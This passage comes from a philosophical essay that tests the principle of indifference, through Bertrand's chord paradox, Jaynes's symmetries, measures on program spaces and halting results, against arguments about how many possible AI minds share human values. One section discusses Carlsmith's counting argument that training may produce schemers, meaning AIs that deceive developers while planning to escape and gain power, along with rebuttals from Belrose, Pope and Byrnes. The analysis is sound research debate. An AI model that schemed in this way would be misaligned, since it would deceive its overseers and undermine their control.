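Cufaro Petroni extends the claim to infinite sets whose members we can list, such as the fractions between 0 and 100. No distribution gives all these fractions the same non-zero probability, so he uses a series of distributions that get ever closer to even. He finds that the probability that the fraction exceeds 50 tends to 1/2, whether we draw the fraction itself or its square.

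His argument works for a list whose entries everyone accepts, but finite lists also lead to contradictions when people disagree about the entries. Norton retells an example from Keynes about a book whose cover we have not seen. We have no reason to favour red over not-red, so red gets 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to black and 1/2 to blue. The cover can have only one of these colours, yet the three probabilities add up to 3/2. Although colours form a continuum, the example uses a finite list of four entries (red, black, blue and "some other colour").

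If we list only two possibilities, that a mind has human values and that it does not, indifference gives human values a credence of 1/2, just as it gives a die roll of 6 a credence of 1/2 if we list only "6" and "not 6". If we instead list 100 goals, one of which is human values, the credence falls to 1 percent. If we then divide that goal into 900 versions, according to how they balance values such as freedom, comfort and fairness, and leave the other 99 goals undivided, the credence rises to 900/999, or about 90 percent. With k entries for human values and m for everything else, the credence is k/(k + m), which can be any fraction between 0 and 1 depending on the k and m we choose.

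Dividing every goal as finely as possible before applying the principle does not reliably solve this problem. It works for two tossed coins, where giving "no heads", "one head" and "two heads" a probability of 1/3 each overlooks that one head can come up in two ways. Norton argues that it works there because we know how people toss coins. If all we know is that two coins are on display, we have no reason to think the four arrangements are equally likely, since a collector may have laid them out to show both sides. Often there is also no finest division. Any band of colours can be divided into narrower bands, and the goal of making paperclips can be divided by size, metal, deadline and so on without end.

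A more promising reply is that the list should describe all goals in equal detail, and that goals unlike ours would then greatly outnumber human ones because they are more varied. This may well be right, but checking that two goals are described in equal detail requires a way to measure detail, so we again have to choose a parametrization.

Norton also has an example in which everyone agrees on a finest division. Someone has chosen one square on a diamond-shaped board of 13 squares, with rows of 1, 3, 5, 3 and 1. If we are indifferent between the five rows, each has a probability of 1/5. The top and bottom squares are each alone in their row, so each has a probability of 1/5. Both are in the central column, so that column must have a probability of at least 2/5. But the board looks the same on its side, so we have equal reason to be indifferent between the five columns, which gives the central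 column a probability of 1/5.

The board is finite, so Cufaro Petroni's claim is too broad if it covers every use of indifference. The board does not refute a narrower claim about one-to-one relabelling, because rows and columns are groups of squares rather than new names for single squares. A defender of indifference can also treat the 13 squares as the natural units and give each a probability of 1/13, which is sensible for a board because we can see the squares.

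Replacing a continuum of minds with a finite list only moves the choice of description to an earlier stage. Suppose a computer stores t to two decimal places, giving 90 values from 0.10 to 0.99. Ten of these are at least 0.9, a share of 11.1 percent. If the computer instead stores t/(1 − t) in steps of one ninth, from 1/9 to 99, there are 891 values, and 811 of them, or 91.0 percent, are at least 9. Relabelling the values in either list doesn't change its share, but the two shares still differ by about as much as they did in the continuous versions.

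### An underspecified question or a counterexample

Bertrand called his question badly posed, and Nicholas Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, points out that this could mean two things. The question may be clear but have no unique answer, like a request to solve a pair of equations that have infinitely many solutions. The chord problem then refutes any principle that is supposed to supply an answer. Or the question may be unclear, and really be several questions at once. We can then separate them, and the principle survives if it answers each one.

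Louis Marinoff argued in 1994 that the question is unclear because Bertrand never said how to generate the chords. In his view, once we specify a procedure, indifference gives a consistent answer for it. Edwin Jaynes thought instead that the question was well posed and that the symmetries of the circle select 1/2. Shackel thinks both arguments fail.

Shackel argues, against Marinoff, that we understand Bertrand's question well enough. The question is about random choice in general, and we don't know which procedure someone will use. The principle of indifference is meant to handle such ignorance, so its defenders can't cite that ignorance as a reason not to apply it. Van Fraassen similarly argues that if someone tells us which quantity is evenly distributed, we no longer need the principle.

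This seems right about the principle as Laplace and Keynes stated it, though Marinoff has a point about practice. When there is a physical procedure, an experiment can sometimes show which description fits. Cufaro Petroni discusses Buffon's needle, in which someone drops a needle onto a floor with parallel lines drawn one needle-length apart. An even spread over the position of the needle's centre and its angle gives a probability of 2/π, or about 0.64, that it crosses a line. An even spread over the positions of its two ends gives 1/2. In four experiments between 1850 and 1901, experimenters used the first formula to estimate π and obtained values between 3.14 and 3.16. If the second description were correct, they should have obtained about 4. Cufaro Petroni allows that they may have leaned towards the number they expected. If the results are sound, they favour the first description, but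 they depend on facts about how needles fall, which someone relying on indifference doesn't have.

Shackel also considers what he calls meta-indifference, which treats every way of spreading probability as equally likely and averages the results. In the example of a mind with two aims, the average of 10.1, 1.1 and 91.0 percent is 34.1 percent. But we chose those three descriptions from infinitely many. If we add an even spread over t², which gives 17.5 percent, the average drops to 29.9 percent. To average over all possible measures, we would need a measure on the set of measures. Shackel argues that this set has no natural measure either, so the original problem returns at this level and at every level above it.

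He traces the trouble to the principle's need for a measure on a continuous space. In the notation used earlier for minds, the principle gives a part A of the space M the probability μ(A)/μ(M), which is undefined until we choose μ. For chords, he finds no natural μ, and he suspects that we could get any probability we like by choosing a suitable measure. This is easy to prove for the mind with two aims. An even spread over t gives 10.1 percent, and an even spread over t¹⁰ gives 61.4 percent. The share approaches 100 percent as the power increases further and zero as the power becomes more and more negative, passing through every value in between.

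Nobody would describe a mind by the tenth power of its concern for human welfare, so this proof alone is little cause for worry. Descriptions that people might reasonably use pose the serious difficulty, and Shackel accepts that we can rule out some descriptions. He rejects the midpoint method for chords because every diameter has the same midpoint, so the method gives the whole set of diameters a probability of zero. This objection seems too strong, since the other two methods also give diameters zero probability. With the endpoint method, only one position of the second end produces a diameter, and with the distance method, only a distance of exactly zero from the centre does. Even if he is right to reject the midpoint method, the other two still give different answers, 1/3 and 1/2.

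Shackel concluded in 2007 that the paradox still refutes the general principle of indifference, but he did not claim to have ruled out a future solution. In *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* (2024), he calls the principle a necessary truth, arguing that it makes no sense to give events different probabilities when we have no reason to distinguish them. In his view, the paradox arises because the principle seems both necessarily true and contradictory. His 2024 book, also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, proposes a solution in which a more general principle limits when indifference applies.

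For the argument from mind space, it matters little whether Marinoff or Shackel is right. If Marinoff is right, "what share of possible minds have human values?" is not a definite question until someone specifies a procedure for drawing minds. If Shackel is right, the question may be definite, but the principle of indifference cannot answer it. Either way, anyone who starts from ignorance and concludes that the share is small has to defend a choice of μ on grounds other than indifference.

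Norton draws a more radical conclusion. He accepts that we should treat possibilities alike when we have no reason to distinguish them, but denies that this means giving them equal probabilities. If we are completely ignorant, he argues, every outcome that could be either true or false has the same degree of support, even one that combines several others. "It has human values", "it lacks human values" and "it wants paperclips" would all be equally well supported, and dividing any of them more finely would not change that. This avoids every contradiction above, but it also means that "it wants paperclips or staples" has no more support than "it wants paperclips", which Norton acknowledges some people find intolerable. They can instead say that a combined outcome has more support than either of its parts and refuse to compare outcomes that exclude each other, but then they cannot say whether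 a mind is more likely to have human values or to lack them.

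## Rules for preferring one description over another

Norton avoids the contradictions by giving up equal probabilities. Other writers keep equal probabilities and add a rule for choosing which description to apply them to. To be useful, such a rule has to favour a description for a reason other than the answer that description gives. It also has to work for minds, even though nobody samples them by a physical procedure such as drawing from a jar or throwing straws at a circle.

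### Symmetries of the chord problem

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the best-known rule in 1973. Bertrand didn't specify the size or position of the circle, or the direction in which an observer faces. Jaynes inferred that these should not affect the answer, so the right distribution of chords must stay the same when we rotate, rescale or shift the circle. He called this the principle of transformation groups. *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) sets out the derivation, which describes each chord by its midpoint.

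First, if the observer's direction makes no difference, the chord's midpoint is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. Only its distance from the centre is left to determine, and rotation can't determine it because turning a chord about the centre doesn't change that distance.

Next comes scale. Let F(s) be the probability that the midpoint lies within a fraction s of the radius. Now draw a smaller circle with the same centre, whose radius is a fraction a of the first. A line that crosses both circles has the same midpoint in each. Among the lines that cross the smaller circle, the share with midpoints within a fraction s of its radius is F(as)/F(a). If size makes no difference, this share must equal F(s), so

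F(as) = F(a) × F(s).

The only continuous functions that satisfy this condition and rise from 0 to 1 are powers, F(s) = s^q, with q greater than zero. A chord is longer than the side of the triangle if its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre, so the probability is (1/2)^q. Spreading the midpoints evenly over distance from the centre gives q = 1, and spreading them evenly over area gives q = 2. Choosing chords by their endpoints doesn't fit any value of q. That method makes a third of the chords longer than the triangle's side in the original circle. But if we extend the chords into lines, about 48 percent of the lines that cross a concentric circle of half the radius form chords longer than the side of the smaller circle's triangle.

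The last step is to shift the circle by a distance b and leave the lines where they are. A line at distance r from the old centre, measured at an angle θ to the shift, lies at distance |r − b cos θ| from the new one. The density of the distance is proportional to r^(q−1), so the shift makes no difference only if

r^(q−1) = |r − b cos θ|^(q−1)

for every b and θ. This requires q = 1, which gives a probability of 1/2. Jaynes then threw long straws at a circle on the floor, and the chords they made fitted this distribution.

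Drory accepts the calculation but denies that the symmetries alone produce the answer. In the last step, Jaynes assumed that the line stays put when the circle moves. That is true of a straw thrown without aiming at the circle, but Drory describes another way to choose a chord, using a dart with a straw that turns freely around it. Wherever the dart lands, we turn the straw until the dart is at the midpoint of the chord. If the circle moves, the midpoint stays put and the chord changes. Requiring the same invariance now gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4.

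He obtains 1/3 by balancing a pointed stick on the circumference and letting it fall. The only shifts that make sense keep the point of release on the circumference, so they are equivalent to rotating the circle about that point. Invariance under these rotations makes every direction of fall equally likely.

| Procedure | What stays put when the circle moves | Probability of a long chord |
|---|---|---|
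| Throwing long straws | The line | 1/2 |
| Throwing darts to mark midpoints | The midpoint | 1/4 |
| Letting a stick fall from the circumference | The point of release and the fallen stick | 1/3 |

Drory tried the third procedure 700 times. The stick fell across the circle 363 times and made a long chord in 123 of them, or 33.9 percent. If the true probability were 1/2, he should have got about 180 long chords, and the chance of 123 or fewer would be less than one in a million. So experiment supports 1/3 for falling sticks and 1/2 for thrown straws. Drory concludes that Jaynes had built his analysis around the throwing of straws, so the straws did not confirm an abstract analysis.

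This seems right, though Jaynes's method is still of some use. Once we know that lines fall without regard to the circle, we can derive the whole distribution of chords from symmetry, without an experiment. Drory recommends the method for this purpose. But it requires us to know how the chords are chosen, which Bertrand's question doesn't specify.

### Averaging over every way to choose

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, try to avoid relying on a particular procedure. They split the paradox into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to say what kind of thing we choose at random, such as a line, a pair of points or a midpoint. The hard problem is to say what "at random" means for that thing. For the hard problem, they propose averaging over every possible way of choosing it, a version of the meta-indifference that Shackel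 rejected.

For a line, they divide the range of possible distances into n cells of equal width. A way of tossing a stick is a nonempty set of cells in which it can land, with equal probability for each cell in the set, so there are 2^n − 1 ways. With two cells, the stick might always land in the left cell, always in the right, or in either with equal probability. The average probability of the left cell is then (1 + 0 + 1/2)/3, or 1/2. They prove that the average is uniform over the cells for any n, and that we can approximate any distribution as closely as we like by using enough cells. As n grows, the probability of a long chord approaches 1/2.

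The same method gives 1/3 for a pair of points and 1/4 for a midpoint. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi see no conflict, because the three answers are to questions about different things. If someone first picks one of the three questions at random, the probability is the average of the three answers, 13/36. They also think they escape Shackel's regress, because they have said what is random and shown how to calculate the average.

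The calculation is sound, but it depends on cutting the range into cells of equal width. Swapping any two cells leaves the full set of selection methods unchanged, so each cell must receive the same average probability, whatever the cells represent. If we cut the edge lengths of van Fraassen's cubes into equal cells, the average probability that the edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2. If we cut the volumes into equal cells, it is 1/8. A cube is being selected in both cases, so saying what is random doesn't decide between them. For the mind with two aims, equal cells of the weight t again give 10.1 percent, and equal cells of the ratio t/(1 − t) again give 91.0 percent. Averaging over all methods therefore reproduces the even spread we assumed when we chose the cells. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi justify their coordinates for lines by calling them simple and "well adapted to the problem", which is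 a judgment about descriptions, not a result of the averaging.

### Changes to a mind that should make no difference

To apply Jaynes's method to minds, we would need a set of changes that leave us exactly as ignorant as before. Renaming the variables in a program is one such change, and so is rearranging its parts without altering what it does. But the resulting mind has the same aims as the original, so we can't use these changes to work out how common those aims are. If every permitted change turns minds with human values into other minds with human values, we can give the whole group any total probability from 0 to 1 without breaking a symmetry. Rotation has the same limitation with chords, since it never turns a short chord into a long one.

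A change of units is more promising. In the mind with two aims, let w be the ratio t/(1 − t), which becomes seven times as large when we measure welfare in good weeks instead of good days. Suppose we require the density of w to have the same form in any unit. The density must then be proportional to 1/w, which means an even spread over the logarithm of w. In the earlier example w ran from 1/9 to 99, and a mind counted as having human values if w was at least 9. The share of such minds is now

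ln(99/9) / ln(99 × 9) = 2.398 / 6.792 = 35.3 percent.

Starting from the opposite ratio, (1 − t)/t, gives the same figure, because the logarithm of 1/w is minus the logarithm of w. The two ratios gave 1.1 and 91.0 percent before, so Jaynes's method has removed the disagreement between them.

The figure still depends on the limits. Lowering the upper limit of t from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the share to 14.5 percent, and raising it to 0.999 increases the share to 51.7 percent. We can't drop the limits, because 1/w would then have an infinite total and could not be normalized.

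Ignorance about units is also a doubtful justification for the requirement. A person who counts in days and a person who counts in weeks can agree about every mind, whatever density they begin with, as long as they convert it correctly. To get 1/w, we also have to treat a mind with a given w and a mind that cares seven times as much about welfare as if nothing we know distinguished them. Drory finds a similar gap in Jaynes's argument, which begins with two observers describing one circle and ends with two circles in different places. Anyone who knows that developers prefer AIs that care about people has a reason to reject this assumption about minds.

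To settle the matter, a symmetry would have to turn aims like ours into quite different aims, as turning a die can move the 6 to where the 1 was. We could swap the words "welfare" and "paperclips" in a description of a mind, but we know different things about welfare and paperclips, so the swap would not leave our knowledge unchanged.

### What explains what

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes a rule based on explanation instead of symmetry. Under his rule, if one variable explains another, we should apply the principle of indifference to the first and use it to work out the probabilities of the second. Belrose and Pope quote the rule from his book *Paradox Lost* in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), but they don't accept it.

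The rule deals well with some of the earlier puzzles. When someone tosses two coins, the way each coin lands explains the number of heads, so we should be indifferent between the four arrangements rather than the three possible numbers of heads. If a machine in the cube factory cuts the cubes to a chosen edge length, the length explains the volume, and the probability of an edge of at most 1 cm is 1/2. If workers instead pour a chosen volume of molten iron into an adjustable mould, the volume explains the length, and the probability is 1/8. To use the rule, we need to know how the factory works, which van Fraassen's puzzle leaves out, but we don't need a record of past cubes.

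Sometimes neither description explains the other. The weight t and the ratio t/(1 − t), for example, state the same fact about what a mind would trade for what, so Huemer's rule can't choose between 10.1 and 91.0 percent. Under the rule, we would have to look for whatever causes the mind to make those trades, and a similar choice of scale could arise in describing that cause.

### Goals and behaviour

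Belrose and Pope discuss Huemer's rule because they think people who worry about AI rely on something like it. They criticize a counting argument in Carlsmith's report on scheming. An AI schemes when it deceives its developers into thinking it shares their aims while planning to escape and gain power. The argument is that an AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. In that sense, more schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which says that the possibility deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer. He grants that this is not especially principled.

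Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to memorize their training examples and fail on new ones, which they generally don't. They blame the principle of indifference and argue against it in general. They argue that people find it plausible because it works for coins and dice, but we design dice to land evenly, and if ordinary coins were unfair we would use something else to make random decisions. The principle also fails for dice if we divide the outcomes more finely. If we are indifferent between all the orientations in which a die could come to rest, we should expect it to balance on a corner. They add the familiar objection that if we list only two outcomes, that an event happens or that it doesn't, the principle gives every event a probability of 1/2.

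The point about design is good. The balanced die is a weaker example, because we know that objects fall over, and the principle applies only when we have no such evidence. Huemer's rule also handles the die. Its orientation in the air helps explain how it lands, and if we spread probability evenly over those orientations, the symmetry of the cube gives each face 1/6.

Belrose and Pope then ask what follows if a restricted form of indifference survives. Suppose an AI stores its goal in a separate component and has a general planning ability that serves whatever goal is stored there. The goal then explains the behaviour, and Huemer's rule would allow indifference between goals but not between behaviours. This would save the counting argument for scheming but not the argument about memorizing networks. Goal realism is their name for the view that goals are basic in this way. They prefer goal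 reductionism, on which an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and talk about its goal summarizes the resulting behaviour.

They offer several arguments against goal realism. The first, which follows the researcher Beren Millidge, is that an AI able to pursue any goal with equal ease must carry a lot of information that its present goal doesn't require. They add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so we shouldn't expect goals and planning to be neatly separated.

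They also argue that an AI might contain an explicit objective and still not pursue it in any general way. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for an operation. A second model, trained on past cases, estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. If the system could consider vastly more plans, they expect it would find some that happen to get low scores, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery.

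A third argument starts from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots, as long as the dots are usually flies. Fodor took this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he wrongly assumed that a frog has one precise goal. On their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training an AI is similar.

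These arguments make it doubtful that goals are the basic variable, but they don't show that behaviour is. Belrose and Pope argue in a note that an agent's goals can't change without changing what it would do in some possible situation, and they take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic. That inference is weak, because a patient's temperature can't change without changing what some possible thermometer would read, yet the reading doesn't explain the fever. In the hospital example, the choice of plan depends on which plans the language model tends to propose and how the second model scores them, and both of these depend on earlier training.

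This is a problem for goal realists too. Huemer's rule is to apply indifference to the most basic variable available. Even if an AI's goals explain its behaviour, something about its training explains its goals, so an even spread over goals would still break the rule. The rule would instead support indifference over features of the training process that we know nothing about, and it is hard to say what share of the resulting minds would have human values.

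Some commenters on the essay accepted its point about neural networks but thought it attacked too crude a version of the counting argument. One argued that counting goals and preferring simple ones give much the same result, because a shorter specification leaves more of a program's bits free, so more programs contain it. If we weight all strings of a given length equally, a specification that fixes 10 bits gets 1,024 times the weight of one that fixes 20. Simple rules that work on new examples then get most of the weight, so counting doesn't predict that networks will merely memorize. The commenter thought counting still gives human values less weight, because "pursue whatever goal happens to be stored here" is a shorter specification than one that names helpfulness.

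Another commenter asked what counting adds once we weight the items by simplicity. Most guesses about the bias of a coin are wrong, but after 600 heads in 1,000 tosses we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. A defender agreed in reply that such an argument always needs a measure, but claimed that human values are rare under every measure that seems reasonable. This differs from the argument from indifference because its strength depends on which measures we have reason to include.

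Belrose has replied to the complaint that the essay leans too heavily on its view of goals by saying that the discussion of goal realism was an argument in the alternative. If the principle of indifference is invalid, the counting argument fails whatever goals are. The discussion of goals is for readers who still accept some form of the principle. This describes the essay's structure fairly, but rejecting the principle isn't enough to establish the essay's conclusion. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, and the failure of the counting argument doesn't by itself make scheming improbable. Their estimate has to rest on separate claims about training, which they give only briefly, such as the claim that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

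### Defending the principle

Some philosophers think the paradoxes are wrongly blamed on the principle of indifference. Roger White argued in 2010 that the contradiction arises before anyone assigns a probability. In the case of the cubes, suppose we are equally undecided between an edge of at most 1 cm and a longer one, and also between four bands of face area: 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 cm². An edge of at most 1 cm gives a face area in the first band, and a longer edge gives one in the other three. So we are as undecided about the first band as about the other three combined, and as undecided about the first band as about the second. If these comparisons carry over from one to the next, we are as undecided about the second band alone as about the second, third and fourth together. That seems absurd, since the combined range includes the second band and two others.

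The argument doesn't use equal probabilities, so giving up the principle of indifference doesn't remove the problem. White thinks we were wrong about at least one of the comparisons. Norton can avoid this diagnosis because he accepts the conclusion that White finds absurd. White's view saves the principle only by limiting it to cases where our evidence really is balanced, and we can't identify those cases just by noticing that we have no preference. Someone who says that we have no more reason to expect one goal than another has to show that this is true.

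Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, states the principle of indifference precisely within a system of logic. In this system, a probability always relates a sentence to a set of sentences that state what we know. Under the principle, if we exchange symbols of the same type throughout both, the probability stays the same, because the symbols are only names and exchanging names in a valid proof leaves it valid. If the exchange also leaves our knowledge unchanged, the original sentence and the altered one must be equally probable.

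Suppose we know only that each of three objects is either red or blue, and that none is both. Swapping "red" and "blue" leaves this knowledge unchanged, so each object has a probability of 1/2 of being red. But no swap of symbols turns "red" into "not red", because "not" is part of the logic and isn't a name. Swanson's principle therefore doesn't assign a probability of 1/2 to every sentence and its denial, and it doesn't support the claim that a mind is as likely as not to have human values.

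Its results for continuous quantities are modest. For a point on a circle, it gives an even spread. For a point on a rod, it requires only that stretches which mirror each other have the same probability, so the point could be much more likely to lie near the ends than in the middle. For an unknown number between 0 and 1, with no further information, it doesn't constrain the probabilities at all. If the weight t is such a number, indifference in this form places no limit on the share of minds with t of at least 0.9.

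Swanson also shows that a harmless-looking definition can change the result. If c is the unknown number and we define d = 1 − c, we can exchange c and d without altering what we know, so c must be as likely to lie in any stretch as in its mirror image. If we instead define d so that the stretches from 0 to 1/3 and from 1/3 to 1 change places, each stretch must have a probability of 1/2. According to Swanson, this happens because the definition changes the problem. We now have two unknown numbers instead of one, and our stated knowledge doesn't include which was the original.

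The same thing can happen with minds. Suppose we call minds that lack human values "alien" and state only that every mind is either humane or alien, and not both. Swapping the two words doesn't change what we have stated, so the principle gives each a probability of 1/2. The reasoning is valid, but the description omits everything that distinguishes humane aims from other aims. Swanson's version of the principle avoids contradiction by making the probability depend on exactly what we state, but what people know about minds is hard to state in full.

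### The charge of circularity

All these repairs may be circular. Suppose someone divides mind space into parts, gives each part the same probability, and justifies this by saying that the parts are equal in size. Their sizes depend on a measure, and if the only reason for using that measure is that it gives these parts equal weight, the justification just repeats the claim. Laplace's definition has the same weakness if "equally possible" cases are those we already consider equally probable.

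This circularity is a serious problem because we can present any opinion as indifference. We can give minds with human values any share we like by spreading probability evenly over a suitable power of t. We can also reproduce any distribution over t in which no single value has a positive probability, by labelling each mind with the total probability of all minds that have a lower t and spreading probability evenly over these labels.

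An appeal to simplicity can run into the same difficulty. Belrose and Pope consider the proposal that an AI is more likely to acquire goals with short descriptions. The length of a description depends on the language, and they point out that short descriptions pick out likely goals if the language is efficient, meaning that it gives likely goals short descriptions. In that case, calling a goal simple only means that it is likely. A defender of the proposal can avoid this by choosing the language in advance for an independent reason, but has to state that reason.

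Evidence can break the circle. For example, we can test whether dice land evenly, as Drory tested his sticks. Facts about how training produces aims could likewise favour one description of minds over another, but anyone who relied on them would no longer need the premise that we have no such evidence.

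## Spreading weight evenly over infinitely many minds

Suppose that someone has chosen a population of minds and a way to describe them, such as Yampolskiy's numbered list of all programs, and can defend both choices. It is still impossible to give every program on this infinite list the same probability, like the faces of a die, although that would be the obvious neutral weighting.

To see why, let each program have probability c. The standard axioms of probability include countable additivity, which says that for any sequence of disjoint events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. So c + c + c + … must equal 1, but no value of c makes this true. The sum is zero if c is zero, and it passes 1 after finitely many terms if c is positive. For example, if c is one in a million, the first 1,000,001 programs have a total probability above 1.

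Unequal probabilities can add up to 1, but they put nearly all the weight on finitely many programs. The running total approaches 1, so for any ε greater than 0, some finite number of programs at the start of the list have a total probability of at least 1 − ε. Suppose we give the nth program the probability w(1 − w)^(n−1). If w is 1/2, the first ten programs have 99.9 percent of the weight. A smaller w spreads the weight more evenly, but finitely many programs still have nearly all of it. If w is one in a million, the first 4.6 million or so have 99 percent, and infinitely many others share the remaining 1 percent.

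Whoever chooses the probabilities therefore also chooses which minds to favour. If at least one program has human values and at least one lacks them, we can assign probabilities that give human values any share between 0 and 1. To keep an even spread, we have to limit the list, replace probabilities with something weaker, or change the axioms.

### Reordering the list

One substitute for an even probability is natural density, which is the fraction of the first n items on a list that have a given property, in the limit as n grows. The odd numbers have a natural density of one half among the whole numbers, although no probability distribution gives every whole number the same probability.

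Natural density depends on the order of the list. Suppose that minds number 10, 20, 30 and so on have human values and all the others lack them, so that human values have a density of 1/10. Now list the same minds in a new order, taking two with human values and then one without:

10, 20, 1, 30, 40, 2, 50, 60, 3, 70, 80, 4, …

Every mind still appears exactly once, because neither group ever runs out. But 2,000 of the first 3,000 entries now have human values, and the density is 2/3. If both groups are infinite, reordering the minds can produce any density from 0 to 1. If only finitely many minds have human values, their density is zero in every order. But Yampolskiy's example of a mind with a favourite number suggests that one benevolent design yields infinitely many benevolent minds.

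Reordering the list also causes a problem for the ever flatter distributions that Cufaro Petroni uses on infinite lists. If we give the nth mind the weight w(1 − w)^(n−1) and let w shrink towards zero, the probability of human values tends to 1/10 along the first list and to 2/3 along the second. His own example, the fractions between 0 and 100, has the same problem. If we list them so that two of every three exceed 50, flattening the weights along that list gives a probability of 2/3 for exceeding 50, instead of his 1/2. Squaring the fractions doesn't change his limit, but the order in which he spreads the weight does.

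A defender can fairly object that the second list is contrived. Its first 3,000 places include minds with human values from as far down the first list as number 20,000, but other minds only up to number 1,111. Listing programs from shortest to longest would rule out this kind of uneven selection.

Even in a fixed order, the share of items with some property may never settle as more are counted. Numbers with an odd number of binary digits, such as 1, 4 to 7, and 16 to 31, make up 68 percent of the numbers up to 31 and 33 percent of those up to 63, and their share keeps swinging between about two thirds and one third. The same can happen with a property people care about, such as whether a program ever stops. *Combinatorics of λ-terms* (Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues, 2016) describes two earlier results on deciding this, which is known as the halting problem. Hamkins and Miasnikov found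 a procedure that solves it for a share of Turing machines that tends to 100 percent as the machines get larger. Bienvenu and colleagues used a different model of the machines and found that the share that halt has no limit.

### A trillion bits

If we limit the length of programs, there are only finitely many, so we can again give each one the same probability. Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* would work, although he didn't use it to say what most minds are like. There are 2^(10^12) strings of exactly a trillion bits, a number with about 301 billion digits.

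Almost all the programs in such a count are close to the maximum length. If every string is a different program, about half of those within the limit have the maximum length, and 99.9 percent have one of the ten greatest lengths. If we raise the limit by ten bits, the programs we counted before make up less than 0.1 percent of the new total. Since the limit of a trillion is arbitrary, we want the share of minds with human values to approach a fixed value as the limit rises. The encoding determines whether it does and what that value is.

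Suppose there are only three minds, with the codes 0, 10 and 11, and the computer ignores any digits after the end of a code, so we can pad each code with whatever digits we like. Of all strings of a given length, half begin with 0, a quarter with 10 and a quarter with 11. If only the mind with code 0 has human values, then 1/2 of the strings encode a mind with human values. If that mind swaps codes with the mind whose code is 10, the share falls to 1/4. If we count each mind once instead of counting strings, the share is 1/3.

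Of the 2^n strings of length n, 2^(n−L) begin with a given program of length L. So if padding is allowed, the program's share stays at 2^−L however high we set the limit on length. If each program counts only once, it is a single string among at least 2^n, and its share goes to zero as the limit rises. The same happens to any finite group of programs, including all the minds anyone has described.

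Padding avoids the impossibility of equal probabilities by giving programs unequal shares. If no code is the beginning of another, the shares 2^−L never add up to more than 1, even for infinitely many programs. For example, the codes 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1. This weighting by description length halves a program's share for each extra bit, so an even spread over strings strongly favors minds with short codes.

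Some programming languages behave like the padded case. *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2013) calls a language "frequent" if, for every program, some fixed share of the programs of every large enough size compute the same function. One example is BF, a recreational language whose programs use only eight characters. For practical languages such as C++, it is hard to tell whether even a weaker version of this property holds.

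In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that counting goals and preferring simple ones give much the same result, and called the two arguments "two sides of the same coin". The bits that a short specification leaves free are the padding. Carlsmith likewise notes that people sometimes present the strict version of his counting argument in terms of simplicity.

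Byrnes is right about padded programs, but the agreement disappears if each program counts once, because short programs then have no advantage. Byrnes also notes that weighting programs by length ignores how long they take to run. He points out that deception needs more computation than honesty, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story. A weighting that penalized running time would therefore give deceptive minds less weight, though he thinks the effect might be tiny.

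The result of such a weighting also depends on how we measure length. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) makes this point about halting. We can easily imagine a universal language, one that can express every computation, in which most programs stop or run forever for some trivial reason.

We can do the same with values by adding a rule to any universal language. Under this rule, a string runs as an ordinary program only if it begins with ten zeros, which the computer then removes. Every other string runs one particular benevolent mind with human values. The new language can still express every mind the old one could, but at least 1,023 of every 1,024 strings of any length above ten now run a mind with human values.

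### Two notations with opposite majorities

David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009) proved in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* that two of the best-known theoretical programming languages disagree about most programs. The languages people use to write software may disagree too, even though they aren't designed to favour one mind.

Logicians devised both languages before there were electronic computers. In the λ-calculus, a program consists of variables, functions and applications of one program to another. The function λx.t takes an input x and returns t, so a computer runs (λx.t)u by putting u in place of x throughout t. Combinatory logic has no variables. Its programs apply three ready-made pieces to one another, by these rules:

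- I u becomes u;
- K u v becomes u;
- S u v w becomes u w (v w).

The two languages have the same computing power, and we can translate programs in either direction. A program is strongly normalizing if it eventually stops no matter what order we carry out its steps in, and the translations preserve this property.

David and colleagues measured the size of a λ-program by counting its functions and applications, and the size of a combinatory program by counting its applications. They considered closed λ-programs, in which every variable belongs to one of the program's own functions. As size grows, the share of programs that are strongly normalizing tends to 100 percent for closed λ-programs and to zero for combinatory programs.

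The second result holds because almost all large combinatory programs contain a part that can run for ever. One such part is the program S I I (S I I). It becomes I (S I I) (I (S I I)), and dropping the two outer I's gives the original program again, so it never stops. It is only one of 30,618 combinatory programs of its size, but any fixed program appears somewhere inside almost every large enough combinatory program, much as any given word appears in a long enough string of random letters.

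In the λ-calculus, a variable can refer to any function that encloses it, and the choice doesn't affect the program's size. Variables can be linked to functions in far more ways in programs that begin with a long series of functions, so these make up nearly all large programs. Variables in a self-contained loop can't refer to functions outside it, so programs that contain any particular loop are rare. David and colleagues show that almost all large programs have such a simple arrangement of functions that they must stop.

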